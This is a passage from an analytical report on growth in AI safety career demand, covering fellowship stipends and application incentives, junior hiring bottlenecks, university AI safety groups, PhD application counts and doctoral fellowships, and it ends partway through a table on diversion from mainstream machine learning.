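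Pay can turn existing interest into applications too. Pivotal's post treats an application as a bet, and its worked examples fit this formula:

expected value = p × (S + I − C) − h × w + £10

Here p is the applicant's chance of getting in, S is the stipend, and C is what the applicant would otherwise earn over the same months. The term I covers everything about the fellowship besides money, such as contacts, career prospects and the good the research might do. The application takes h hours, each worth w to the applicant, and the £10 is the value of what people learn by applying.

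One of the post's hypothetical applicants is an early-career professional who would give up £16,000 of salary, values their time at £60 an hour and puts I at £10,000. With a stipend of £7,500 and a three-hour application, applying is worthwhile only if their chance of getting in is above 11%. The threshold drops to 7% if the application takes two hours, or to 5% if it takes three but the stipend is £9,500, as it is for Pivotal's senior fellows. Someone in the same position who puts their chances at 8% would apply in the second and third cases but not in the first, even though they care about AI safety equally in all three.

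*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) reports a stipend totalling about $65,000 over four months. The weekly rate is roughly three times that of MATS in summer 2026. Applicants need no publications or previous machine learning experience. According to the job description, between 25% and 50% of fellows in past cohorts received a full-time offer from Anthropic. A student who simply wants to work at a leading AI company therefore has good reason to apply.

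The number of applicants who come for the money is unknown, because Anthropic has not published application numbers from before and after a change in pay. MATS's summer applicant pool more than doubled in 2024 after the program cut its stipend, which is the best evidence that pay matters less than one might think.

Advertising brings in people who had not heard of a programme, and it can also change what sort of people apply. The headline of Rumage's article on the technology jobs site Built In presents the Anthropic fellowship as good pay and "a Shot at an AI Career". In September 2026, USC Viterbi's careers office advertised the fellowship to engineering students (*Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program*, 2026). By then the fellowship had tracks in machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy, as well as AI safety and AI security. Someone who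 applies to make training runs faster may well be better counted under mainstream machine learning. Future totals for the fellowship will overstate demand for AI safety research unless Anthropic breaks them down by track.

Other programmes, including MATS with its new tracks for autumn 2026, have also widened their scope. SPAR offered more than 130 projects in spring 2026, about 50% more than in the previous round, and 11 of them were in biosecurity, a new field for the programme. Biosecurity therefore accounts for about a quarter of the roughly 43 added projects, or possibly less, because SPAR lists some projects under more than one heading. A biology student who applies for a biosecurity project adds to the applicant pool of an AI safety programme without necessarily wanting to do AI safety research.

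Applications could therefore have grown without any change in underlying interest, though interest may have changed too. Funders may also have paid for more places because programmes were turning away good people. More places do not always bring more applicants, as the apparently flat first-stage pool at MATS in summer 2026 suggests. Places and applications have clearly grown together since 2023, but the public figures are too limited to show how much of the growth in one caused the growth in the other.

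### Too many applicants and too few hires

Most fellowships last a few months, and many fellows then need a job. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* counted the equivalent of 620 full-time technical staff at AI safety organisations. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Kidd said the field was growing by about 25% a year. At that rate, a field of 620 would add about 155 technical jobs a year, while at least 2,000 people are due to finish research fellowships in 2026.

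The comparison exaggerates the problem, partly because the fellowship total includes people who work on governance, students who go back to their degrees, and people who do two programmes in a year. The figure of 620 is also probably too low. Kidd said that 80% of MATS's 446 alumni had gone on to permanent jobs in AI safety, which would be about 357 people from one fellowship. Some of those work on governance or as independent researchers, but MATS alone is still unlikely to have supplied close to half the field. Even with three times as many new jobs, there would be four or five fellows for each one.

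Employers nevertheless say they struggle to hire, and MATS has interviewed them about it twice. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (Kidd, 2024) is based on 31 interviews from the winter and spring of 2024 with senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and others.

Kidd sorted the people technical teams wanted into three types. Iterators run experiments to advance existing lines of research, and they made up most of the hiring. Connectors turn theoretical arguments into new lines of research. Teams rarely hired them, despite wide admiration for them, because the good ones were usually already running organisations. Amplifiers manage and support other researchers, and teams of about 10 to 30 people wanted them most. A student learning to run good experiments in 2024 was therefore training for the most common kind of job in the field.

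By late 2025 it was clearer that the obstacle was a lack of supervisors. John Teichman of MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders between October and December. According to Żurek's summary of the findings, experienced researchers are so scarce that organisations have become "hyper-selective" and look for people who can contribute without much supervision. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well. If a team has four senior researchers who can each supervise three people, it has room for 12 juniors. Money for ten more salaries would then be of little use unless one of the ten could supervise the others.

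Kidd described the same difficulty in January 2026. Kidd said Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year, and one manager there was thought to have 18 direct reports. A team growing that fast needs recruits who can soon lead others, which people who have retrained for a few months can rarely do.

The employers' and applicants' complaints are therefore compatible. Organisations have too few senior people to take on many of the junior people who apply. More fellowships for beginners would increase the number of junior applicants without making senior people easier to find, at least until some of the beginners become senior themselves.

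Better AI tools seem to be making this worse. Teichman's interviewees said experienced engineers got more out of coding agents than junior ones because they could tell when the code was badly designed. Juniors were more likely to accept bad code, which someone then had to rewrite. The interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years.

All of this comes from interviews with employers, conducted by a fellowship that exists to supply them with staff. Employers in most industries say that good people are hard to find. Data on how long vacancies stay open and how many acceptable candidates apply for each would be better evidence.

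The field may also turn away people who could do the work. Żurek notes that even the best ways of assessing candidates correlate only moderately with later performance, and that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. Too few applicants may have been good enough, or reviewers with thousands of forms to read may have missed some who were. Comparing the later work of applicants who narrowly missed a place with that of those accepted would help distinguish these explanations, but none of the main programmes has published such a comparison.

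The mismatch is different outside research. Organisations need people to run programmes, manage operations and make grants, and Żurek reports that these openings often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the requirements. Employers usually want someone who already knows the field well, but the fellowships that teach it mostly select for research skills, so capable administrators have few ways to enter it.

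People who get a fellowship have much better prospects than the general shortage of jobs suggests. Anthropic says that over 35% of its past fellows later joined the company full-time. Some of them would no doubt have found work in the field anyway, since a programme that takes perhaps one applicant in 50 is choosing people whom other employers would also want.

People who finish a fellowship without a job often apply for another. Clay found in the alumni profiles behind *Where do AI safety fellows go?* that over 10% of fellows had done another fellowship after their first. The share who applied must be higher, since this figure includes only those who were accepted. If jobs become scarcer while the number of fellowships keeps growing, applications could keep rising for some time even with fewer newcomers applying.

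## University AI safety groups

Many students join an AI safety group at their university before they apply for a fellowship. There are far more of these groups than in early 2022, which suggests that student interest has grown. The number of groups also depends on having people to run them and, usually, outside funding, so it can change even if students' interests stay the same.

### A group's year

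Most groups build the year around an introductory reading course. Organisers advertise it at club fairs and on mailing lists, then divide applicants into small cohorts that meet every week. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv describe a six-week course at Georgia Tech, condensed from BlueDot's, in which cohorts of six to eight students met for ninety minutes a week. MIT AI Alignment runs an eight-week course with two hours of meetings a week and free food, and requires no background in AI.

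Students who want to go further can join a paper-reading group, work through ARENA's programming exercises or start a research project. The projects are hard to finish. Georgia Tech's organisers sorted people into teams and mentored them, but the group expects only two of the six projects to lead to anything publishable, mainly because participants and organisers ran out of time, according to its *Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative retrospective 2025 2026*. Harvard's group (AISST) and MIT's group hold joint weekend workshops every semester, where students meet professional researchers.

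Organisers also refer promising members to outside programmes. More than 15 members of Georgia Tech's group moved on to paid fellowships or full-time jobs in 2025–26, including places at MATS, Astra and Anthropic, though its organisers call that year an outlier. At the end of the academic year, graduating organisers have to find successors.

*Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* describes how Lucy and Josh founded a group at the University of British Columbia (UBC). In May 2024 they met organisers from other universities at a three-day workshop. UBC had a strong computer science programme but no visible AI safety community, and they decided to start one in their final year. A mentoring programme helped them plan over the summer. They found the rest of their four-person team through Slack and Discord channels, events and the university's effective altruism club (effective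 altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good). Josh built a website in less than a day, and more than 50 people came to the launch event.

That mentoring programme is now the Pathfinder Fellowship, which belongs to Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024 that also runs SPAR. Organisers apply through a form, *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!* (2026), which takes about an hour. Kairos gives each group $500 at first and more once the organisers have drafted a budget, and it pairs the organisers with someone who has run a group before.

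### Counting the groups

Nobody has published a consistent count of groups over time. The available numbers come from three sources that counted different things.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2022 | 16 | Groups worldwide known to one organiser |
| November 2022 | About 30 | The same organiser's later estimate |
| Before mid-2025 | Over 35 | Universities where Kairos's earlier programme had helped organisers |
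| Autumn 2025 | 51 | Universities with a Pathfinder fellow, in 11 countries |
| July 2026 | 37 | Groups at the top 100 US universities |

The two earliest figures come from *AI safety university groups* (2022) and include effective altruism clubs that ran an AI safety course. The post asked readers to report missing groups, so some of the apparent doubling within 2022 may be due to more complete counting. Still, groups were clearly spreading before Hinton's and Bengio's warnings in 2023.

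Kairos's figure of over 35 is a running total, so it may include universities whose groups had since closed. The autumn 2025 figure covers a single round, in which Kairos had 65 fellows at 51 universities. It includes groups that did not exist yet, because Kairos also accepts students who plan to found one. It excludes groups whose experienced organisers wanted money but no mentor, because they could apply for a separate grant.

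Kairos (2026) reports that Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100, but there is no count of universities for 2026. At the autumn 2025 ratio of about 1.3 fellows per university, 100 fellows would come from about 78 universities. The true number could well be lower, because Kairos now recommends that all of a group's main organisers apply, and each must apply separately.

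The count with the clearest denominator, from Jason Chin and Thomas Rodskog's *Help us launch AI safety university groups* (2026), shows that most of 100 leading American universities still had no group in July 2026. Even among the top 30, the universities without one had about 200,000 students in total. There is no earlier count of the same 100 universities, so this one cannot show how fast groups have spread.

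Groups also vary widely in size, which a count of groups does not reflect. The Safety, Alignment, Future, & Ethics of AI club at the University of Arizona lists two officers, five members and no events. MIT AI Alignment reports more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people on its Slack.

### Applications and attendance

Applications to the introductory courses are closer to a measure of student interest. Only a few groups have published them.

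| Group | Period | Applications | Places or participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard and MIT | Autumn 2022 | Over 230 | About 130 enrolled |
| UBC | 2024–25 | 84 | 32 in the first term, two cohorts in the second |
| Georgia Tech | 2024–25 | Over 160 | 16 cohorts of 6–8 |
| Georgia Tech | 2025–26 | 359 | About 169 accepted |

Applications for the technical course run by Georgia Tech's AI safety group rose by a little under 50% in a year, from just over 160 to 238 in 2025–26. The group's total for 2025–26 was 359, more than double the earlier figure, but it includes 121 applications for a policy course, while the earlier figure covers only the technical course. People who were not students sent 73 of the 359 applications. Some applicants may have applied twice, because the group rejected about two-thirds of its autumn applicants and ran the courses again in the spring.

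Many people who start a course do not finish it. At Georgia Tech, cohorts in the technical course shrank by about half and those in the policy course by about 15%, which would leave roughly 100 of the 169. Yixiong and Parv estimated a year earlier that fewer than 20% of people who took the course became engaged members. At Harvard and MIT, about 60 of the 130 people who enrolled in autumn 2022 were still attending near the end of the term, according to an update from the Harvard AI Safety Team and MIT AI Alignment.

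Membership figures are harder to compare. The Harvard Crimson reported in March 2023 that Harvard's group had grown to 35 students from Harvard and MIT, with about 50 others taking its course. MIT AI Alignment's 300 active members include people from elsewhere in the Boston area, and the group does not define "active". Members must have completed the introductory course or have equivalent knowledge, so membership takes more commitment than joining a Slack workspace. AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship* mentions more than a hundred applicants a semester, about half of them accepted. That figure could be several years old, because AISST was still using the same sentence in 2026 on a page that listed no course later than autumn 2023.

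### Organisers and money

Penn's AI safety group was quite active until late 2024 and then lapsed. Hazem and galchen2 (2026), in *Help (re)start AI Safety at UPenn!*, announced on 5 August that two students about to start their second year were reviving it. The students were still trying to regain access to the old group's email and Slack. Interest in the subject had continued on campus, and Penn's research centre for safe and explainable AI ran an AI safety reading group that summer, mostly for people other than undergraduates.

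On 16 July, Chin and Rodskog listed Penn among the universities without an AI safety group. Three weeks later, Penn had two organisers, two mentors and a place in Pathfinder. A count of groups would have risen by one between July and August, though very few Penn students are likely to have changed their minds about AI safety in that time.

Groups have also formed and disbanded at universities other than Penn, which a net count does not show. The 2022 list of groups included effective altruism clubs at New York University and the University of Virginia. New York University is on Chin and Rodskog's 2026 list of places without an AI safety group. So is the University of Southern California, where a student said in late 2022 that they had just helped start one. At Virginia, Chin founded a new group in the final year of a degree, having first come across AI safety only in the summer of 2025.

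Running a group is a lot of work. At Harvard and MIT in autumn 2022, more than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on it, several of them nearly full time. Chin and Rodskog add that founders have to speak in public and become known on campus as "the AI safety person", usually alone. Successors can be scarce even when a group is popular. At UBC, only one participant from the first term's course wanted to help lead the second. The group eventually found successors and had a team of 12 by the end of its first year.

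Open Philanthropy paid for UBC's group, which spent most of its budget on food. Dinner cost 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head, which most clubs at UBC could not afford. In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its funding programme for university groups and passed most of the AI safety groups to Kairos. Much of the money still comes from the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving. Kairos has since raised $50 million from it to cover two years of all its programmes. Coefficient Giving also funds MIT's group, according to MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA*. If the foundation changed its mind, groups on dozens of campuses could therefore open or close at once.

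The support seems to have been decisive for some groups. An organiser at Fundação Getulio Vargas in Brazil says in a testimonial for Kairos's *Pathfinder Fellowship* that they believe their group would not exist without the programme. However, Kairos chose the testimonial for its own website, where groups that managed without help would not appear.

Chin and Rodskog now recruit group founders directly. Their AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, searches LinkedIn, Reddit and Discord for suitable students and asks readers to refer possible candidates, with "a low bar". If a short introductory call goes well, the initiative helps the candidate find fellow organisers, build a website and apply to Pathfinder. It may also lend them organisers from other universities for the first term. Any increase in the number of groups in autumn 2026 will partly reflect this search.

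### Do groups reveal interest or produce it?

If 60 students apply for a course run by a university's first AI safety group, they may have cared about AI safety for years and had nowhere to go, or they may not have thought about it until they saw a poster offering free dinner. If they were already interested, the group has revealed interest that had other causes, perhaps including warnings from well-known academics. If the group created the interest, the growth comes from a foundation paying for groups, and those warnings explain less of it.

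New groups fill up quickly, which suggests that some students were already interested. Lucy and Josh hoped to get one to three students excited about AI safety, and 58 applied for their first course. The Harvard and MIT course drew its 230 applicants in autumn 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and well before Hinton left Google. Founders, too, often arrive at university already interested. University of Toronto Economics' *Studying AI safety through student collaboration* profiles Joseph Kostousov, who learned about the problem in his last year of high school and later started Toronto's group with money from Kairos. Kostousov cites Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, but this doesn't mean that Hinton prompted his interest.

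However, applications for an introductory course may show an interest in AI rather than in safety. When Georgia Tech's effective altruism club first ran one in 2022, it gave a free book to everyone who filled in a one-minute interest form, and its publicity stressed cutting-edge deep learning research. *AI safety university groups* advises organisers to leave "existential risk" out of their advertising. Harvard's and MIT's organisers presented alignment mainly as interesting technical problems. At UBC, where the founders advertised a broad range of concerns, most members wanted to talk more about present-day harms and less about extinction.

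That first Georgia Tech course is also the best evidence that groups produce interest in AI safety. About 15 of its 33 participants planned to work in the field afterwards, and about 30 had had no previous contact with the effective altruism club. But no one seems to have asked about their plans beforehand. Students with no contact with the club could also have already known about AI safety, and some participants had heard of it from YouTube or online forums.

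At the first and last sessions of UBC's autumn course, participants rated on a five-point scale whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The answers hardly changed, which surprised Josh, who had expected good arguments to redirect many students. People who lost interest were presumably more likely to drop out, which alone should have raised the final average, so the course's real effect may have been even smaller.

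The samples were tiny, though, with 22 responses at the start and 16 at the end. If answers varied with a standard deviation of about one point, the averages would have had to differ by roughly 0.65 points to stand out from chance:

1.96 × √(1/22 + 1/16) ≈ 0.64

A large effect on everyone is therefore unlikely, but the survey could easily have missed a large effect on two or three people. About seven former participants in UBC's programmes now work in AI safety. Lucy and Josh guess that the group contributed to at least some of their decisions to enter the field.

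Almost all the members of Georgia Tech's AI safety group who have completed competitive fellowships, or who seem likely to stay in the field, expressed interest in AI safety early on. The organisers conclude that they should concentrate on such people, and already give them more attention, introductions and encouragement than other members. That attention may explain some of their success. "Early on" could also mean soon after joining, in which case the group's course may have sparked their interest. One former member says the group played a substantial part in introducing them to the risks of AI, and in a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks, university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers.

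Interest also clearly comes from sources other than university groups. SPAR, which has no application figure in the table above, received 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, according to Kairos. Many applicants across Kairos's programmes said that recent events, such as the appearance of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model, triggered their interest. The number of serious applicants has probably grown by much less than a factor of 2.5, because Kairos thinks many more of the applications are now of low quality and the two rounds fell in different seasons. Even so, university groups cannot have grown fast enough in six months to explain most of the increase.

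University groups probably increase demand more by getting students with a vague interest to act than by creating new interest. For example, if a student who has worried about AI since high school applies to SPAR because an organiser suggested it, the group has added an applicant without changing the student's views.

SPAR and MATS could learn more by comparing applicant numbers from universities where the Seeding Initiative starts a group with those from universities on Chin and Rodskog's list where it does not. The comparison would be imperfect because the initiative needs a willing founder to start a group, and universities that have one may already have more interested students.

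## Doctoral applications that name alignment or safety

PhD applications could be better evidence than fellowship applications of diversion, in which people who would otherwise have gone into mainstream machine learning enter AI safety research instead. Applicants to machine learning departments already plan to do machine learning research of some kind, so if a growing share of them named alignment or safety, those topics would be gaining on others.

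No university is known to publish the share of its doctoral applications that name alignment or safety. Berkeley, Toronto, Montreal, MIT, Cambridge and Oxford have all had professors who supervise safety research, but none of them, and no admissions committee, is known to have given a figure for even one year.

The closest thing to testimony is on Dylan Hadfield-Menell's website. Hadfield-Menell, who runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, asks prospective students to fill in an interest form instead of emailing, and declines meetings because of a "high volume of inquiries". The website gives no count or comparison with earlier years, and a professor in any fashionable area of AI could write the same. The responses to the form, sorted by year, would be more useful.

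Testimony from safety professors would also be based on an unusual set of applications. Gleave (2020), in *Careers in Beneficial AI Research*, described admissions at Berkeley, where Gleave was then a doctoral student. Graduate students in AI usually screened the applications first, and the shortlisted ones then went to professors whom the applicants had named or who worked on relevant topics. Most of the applications that reach an alignment professor could therefore mention safety, even if only a few percent of the department's applicants do.

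### Interest and candour

Applicants usually name their research interests in the statement of purpose, an essay that American doctoral programmes require. They write it to get in, so it reflects what they think reviewers want to read as well as what they want to study.

Applicants who cared about AI safety used to get advice to play it down. Gleave recommended two or three sentences on social impact and warned against moral philosophy, since applicants might insult a reviewer by implying that the reviewer's field was not a "high priority". He advised them to write something that would appeal to both Stuart Russell, who founded Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), and Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer who disagrees with Russell about the dangers of AI. Gleave's guide gives July 2020 as its last update, but parts of it must be later because it mentions Anthropic, which did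 not exist until 2021.

Replies in *Is interest in alignment worth mentioning for grad school applications?*, a forum discussion apparently from 2022, were more cautious still. One person thought that talk of existential risks, such as human extinction, would put off most potential supervisors. They suggested describing safety in mainstream terms, or choosing a problem such as interpretability that would interest a supervisor on technical grounds. They were writing a thesis proposal and had not yet worked out how to mention their own motivations. Another advised applicants to bring up alignment only with supervisors who worked on it. A third had mentioned Bostrom's *Superintelligence* rather vaguely in a personal statement and still got into respectable programmes.

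The student who started the discussion had the opposite worry, that mentioning alignment might look too ordinary to help an application. They guessed, without data, that dozens or even hundreds of people were applying to Stanford because of alignment. Their worry shows that applicants could also become less open about an interest as it becomes more common.

An applicant who took the cautious advice would have written about robustness or interpretability, as many mainstream applicants do. Reviewers might have missed even an explicit mention of alignment or safety if it took up only two sentences. A colleague of Gleave's spent about eight minutes on each of 120 applications, each 20 or 30 pages long, and thought most reviewers spent less.

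The number of mentions thus depends on interest and on candour:

share of applications that mention safety = share of applicants who care about it × share of those who say so

Suppose that 5% of applicants care about safety every year. If 20% of them say so in their applications in the first year and 80% in the last, the share of applications that mention safety rises from 1% to 4%, even though the share of applicants who care about it hasn't changed. An admissions committee would see the same rise if the share who cared grew from 5% to 20% and only 20% of them said so each year.

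Some applicants may also name safety because they think it will help them. If 3% of the other 95% did so in the last year, mentions would reach almost 7%:

0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 0.0685

Nobody has measured how many applicants who care about safety say so. Applicants have probably become more open about it, because the warnings from Hinton and Bengio gave them respected names to cite. More departments may also have someone who wants to supervise the work, in which case students who follow the advice to raise alignment only with such people would mention it more often. Departments could count mentions in old statements, but that would not show what applicants had left out. An anonymous annual survey of applicants would give a much better estimate.

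### Doctoral fellowships

Applicants for doctoral funding tied to AI safety have good reason to mention the subject, so changes in how openly applicants state their interest matter less here. Three funders have published how many awards they made, but only two have published how many people applied, and neither figure covers 2022 to 2024.

| Class | Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship | Vitalik Buterin fellowship | Cooperative AI fellowship |
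|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8 | – | – |
| 2020 | 10 | – | – |
| 2021 | 4 or 5, from 397 applicants | – | – |
| 2022 | 11 | 8 | – |
| 2023 | – | 3 | – |
| 2024 | – | 2 | – |
| 2025 | – | 2 | From 177 applications |
| 2026 | – | – | 14, from 240 applications |

The largest and oldest applicant count comes from Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2021), which reports 397 applicants for a class of four, although it profiles five people. The foundation wanted students who would make the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. That is broader than AI safety, and one fellow had previously applied machine learning to structural biology, industrial control and robotics. Many of the 397 were probably good machine learning students who needed money. Even so, several hundred people were willing to claim an interest in AI's long-term effects two years before the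 warnings of 2023.

The only growth rate comes from the Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on how AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict. Its *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications for the first round. The second round drew 240, just over a third more. Some growth was likely whatever students thought about safety, because a programme is better known in its second year than in its first.

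The fellowship is also open to people who have already started a doctorate. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's profiles, at least nine of the 14 fellows in the 2026 class were doctoral students, and two others were at MATS. Some applicants have therefore already been admitted by a department, perhaps to work on something else. The next count will come from the foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*, which takes applications until 20 December 2026.

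The Buterin fellowship most closely fits AI safety in the narrow sense, because it funds only research on existential risk from AI. Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* lists the winners but not the number of applicants. Winners fell from eight in 2022 to two in 2025. Falling demand is unlikely to explain so few awards, because the applicant pool at MATS more than doubled between the summers of 2023 and 2025. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, took no applications in autumn 2026 while it reconsidered the programme.

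Applicant numbers would be hard to interpret even if the institute released them. Fellows must agree to give half their gross pay, including half of any stock options, to charity if they join a company such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind within two years of finishing. A student who wants to do safety research at one of those companies therefore has good reason to look for funding elsewhere.

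### CHAI, doctoral centres and supervisors

Counts of students at CHAI are too small to be useful, and they lag well behind decisions to apply. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) counted two new graduate students and four who finished in the year to May 2023. The two had probably applied by December 2021, since American programmes mostly take applications in December for the following autumn. A student who decided on a doctorate because of Hinton's warnings in May 2023 could have applied that winter and started in autumn 2024. CHAI also takes interns, and its undated list of mentors for them has seven names. Neither *Progress Report* nor the list gives the number of applicants.

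Britain has opened a doctoral centre for AI safety. The University of York announced it in December 2023 as the country's only multidisciplinary doctoral programme devoted solely to the subject (*Applications now open for PhD in Safe AI*, 2023). The university's *Applicant FAQs* put the intake at about 12 students a year, or 60 over five years. The centre's full name refers to the "safety assurance" of autonomous systems, a field that grew out of safety engineering. Some of its students would not count as AI safety researchers under the fellowships' narrower definition.

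The name of the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI is an even worse guide to what it covers. According to its paper *Training the next generation of experts in methods of safe and trusted AI*, the centre concentrates on symbolic AI, which represents knowledge in explicit terms that people can check. Most alignment researchers instead work on neural networks, which are hard to understand because they lack such terms.

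UKRI, the public body that funds the newer British centres, asks each AI centre it chose in 2023 how many formal applications it received and how many people it interviewed. As far as is known, it has not published the answers. The answers would show whether York attracts more applicants per place than centres for AI in other fields, a fairer test than York's numbers alone.

Lists of willing supervisors measure the supply of PhD places. 80,000 Hours' *Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, which is undated and partly out of date, has 58 names, including Bengio at Montreal and 11 people under interpretability. If each took one safety student a year, together they would take about half as many people as MATS does in one summer cohort. Some would take none, because many also work on other topics. Zhijing Jin at Toronto, who is on the list, held a Buterin fellowship from 2022, so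 doctoral funding can, after several years, produce supervisors as well as students.

Academics are willing to apply for money to work on alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute reports that the first round of its Alignment Project grant programme received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. Successful applicants may use the money to hire doctoral students, but most applicants were presumably established researchers. There was also no earlier round to compare with, so the figures can't show whether interest has grown.

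### The growth of computing doctorates in general

Doctoral applications as a whole have grown very fast, so any count of safety applicants has to be compared with that growth. The Computing Research Association surveys computing departments in North America every year. Its *Doctoral Programs* tracks 63 departments that answered every year from 2020 to 2025.

| Measure, same 63 departments | Earlier year | 2025 | Change |
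|---|---|---|---|
| PhD applications, international | 15,469 (2022) | 29,071 | +88% |
| PhD applications, domestic | 4,444 (2022) | 6,419 | +44% |
| PhD applications, both | 19,913 (2022) | 35,490 | +78% |
| New computer science doctoral students | 1,714 (2021) | 1,446 | −16% |

Applications rose by about 21% a year. Judging by the dates in the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the 2025 figures are for students who started that autumn, so most people in the 2022 total would have applied around December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT's release. The period therefore includes both that release and the warnings of 2023, and a rise of this size would not be surprising even without the warnings.

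If a steady 1% of applications had mentioned safety, the 63 departments would have received about 200 such applications in 2022 and 355 in 2025. A professor could correctly report nearly twice as many applicants interested in safety, even though safety had not become more popular relative to other topics. If the share had instead risen to 4%, as in the invented example, the departments would have received about 1,420 in 2025, a sevenfold increase. Researchers therefore need to know the share of applications that mention safety, not just the number, to distinguish a shift towards safety from the growth of computing.

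These figures cover all of computing, including databases and computer architecture, and the survey does not split applications by topic. AI and machine learning were the most common specialities among new graduates in 2025. Applications to work on AI may well have grown faster than the total. If so, growth in safety applications should be compared with a rate higher than 21%.

The survey also counts applications rather than people. In 2025 the 141 departments that answered made 5,955 offers and enrolled 3,140 new doctoral students, or nearly two offers for each student who started. Some people who declined will have left academia, but many must have held offers from several departments. If applicants now apply to more departments than they did in 2022, the number of applicants has grown by less than 78%.

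By contrast, the number of new computer science students in the 63 departments fell by 15% between 2024 and 2025 alone. Like the number of fellowship places, enrolment depends largely on money.

In the United States, applications may since have stopped rising. Miller and Smith (2026), in *New PhD Admissions Data Show Threat to U.S. STEM Workforce, Breakthroughs, Innovations*, cover all fields at 55 research universities. For autumn 2026, international applications fell by 21% and domestic ones rose by 3%, while the universities admitted 15% fewer people. Miller and Smith blame uncertain federal research funding for the cut in admissions. They work for an association of universities that wants more of that funding, but the counts come from its members' records. There is no separate figure for computing, where international students sent 77% of applications in 2025, so a similar fall would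 be severe.

ELLIS, a network of European AI researchers, runs a joint doctoral programme in machine learning generally, with a central application portal. More than 3,160 people registered in the round that ended in mid-2024 (ELLIS, 2024), and around 3,200 a year later (ELLIS, 2025). Registrations then rose 41% to about 4,500 in the 2025–26 round. Fewer than half of those people completed an application, but the 2,111 who did were 43% more than the year before, ELLIS reports. The programme took 121 of them.

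Registrations were almost flat between the first two rounds after Hinton's and Bengio's warnings. Three-quarters of ELLIS applicants in 2025–26 were not European, so some of the later jump may have come from students who would previously have applied to the United States. Completed applications to ELLIS grew slightly faster that winter than applications to the Cooperative AI fellowship. The fellowship provides the only growth rate available for safety-related doctoral funding, and ELLIS provides the closest comparison for machine learning in general.

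### A doctorate or a fellowship

Counts of doctoral applications could also leave out much of the growth in demand because students who want to do safety research increasingly have other options. Suppose 1,000 students want to enter the field and 60% apply for a doctorate. If the number of students doubles but only 30% apply, departments still see 600 applicants and would conclude that demand had not grown.

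Many people in the field argue against a doctorate. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, an undated post by someone who left a German doctorate in technical AI safety, argues that doctoral students have too little computing power for many experiments on large models, have no access to companies' unpublished models, and learn late which problems matter in practice. It also argues that AI safety employers care more about good work than degrees, and points out that the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic had no graduate degree. The post recommends trying a fellowship first.

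A doctorate takes three to seven years, depending on the country, and students usually apply most of a year before they start. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), Gleave compares the length of a doctorate with the time that people who want to lead research have before AI changes the field beyond recognition. Someone with ten years would finish with around five left to lead research, while someone with five would finish just as their time ran out. A student who expects very powerful AI soon, and is worried about it for that reason, therefore has less reason to start a doctorate than one who is relaxed about it, so the most alarmed students may be the most likely to be missing from doctoral applications.

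Short fellowships also pay more per week than doctoral funding. The Buterin doctoral fellowship's $40,000 annual stipend comes to about $770 a week, compared with $1,250 at MATS and $3,850 at Anthropic. The doctoral funding lasts five years and covers tuition, so it is worth far more in total, but it looks modest next to the salary a company might offer someone after a few months as a fellow. Short projects can also produce notable research. Fellows at Anthropic studied how a model trained on number sequences from another model can pick up that model's preference for owls, even though the numbers have no apparent connection to owls.

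AI safety fellowships now recruit in places where doctoral programmes might. MATS advertised its summer 2026 round on a mailing list for people who work with language data, most of whom have no particular connection to AI safety. A student who saw the notice while preparing PhD applications could well have applied to MATS too.

Gleave thought that early-career safety researchers undervalued doctorates and that too many of them chose independent research or engineering jobs. A large part of what a doctorate offers is a good supervisor, who may see at once that an idea will fail when testing it can take six months. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* notes that a doctorate is still necessary to become a professor. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* adds that government agencies care more about degrees than small start-ups do. These are the views of people who took or recommend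 one of these routes, and nobody has published figures on how many students choose each.

The last of these posts urges people to apply even if a doctorate is not their first choice, since they can decide later. People who follow this advice are counted as doctoral applicants even though they may not want a doctorate. The two routes also overlap, because students can do a fellowship before or during a doctorate. If universities admit fewer people, some of those they reject will apply for fellowships instead.

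Unlike a fellow, a safety student who enters an ordinary department may shift one of its places to safety research, even if the student had planned to work on safety all along. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* concedes that such a student might take a place from someone with no interest in safety, whereas a safety organisation would have hired another safety researcher.

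## Would these students otherwise have entered mainstream machine learning?

Diversion means that a person who would otherwise have gone into mainstream machine learning enters AI safety research instead. Their current work is easy to check, but nobody can observe what they would have done otherwise. The answer also depends on which influence we imagine removing. Without a fellowship, a student might still have done safety research alone, but if the same student had never worried about AI, they might have joined a company that builds film recommendations.

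The same counts also include people who decided on safety research years ago and have only now found an opening, and people who would otherwise have stayed in physics, software, finance or policy. They also include researchers who relabel work they would have done anyway, and people who do safety research mainly because they want a job at a leading AI company and think this is the easiest way to get one.

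| Case | Effect on AI safety research | Effect on mainstream machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion | One more researcher | One fewer |
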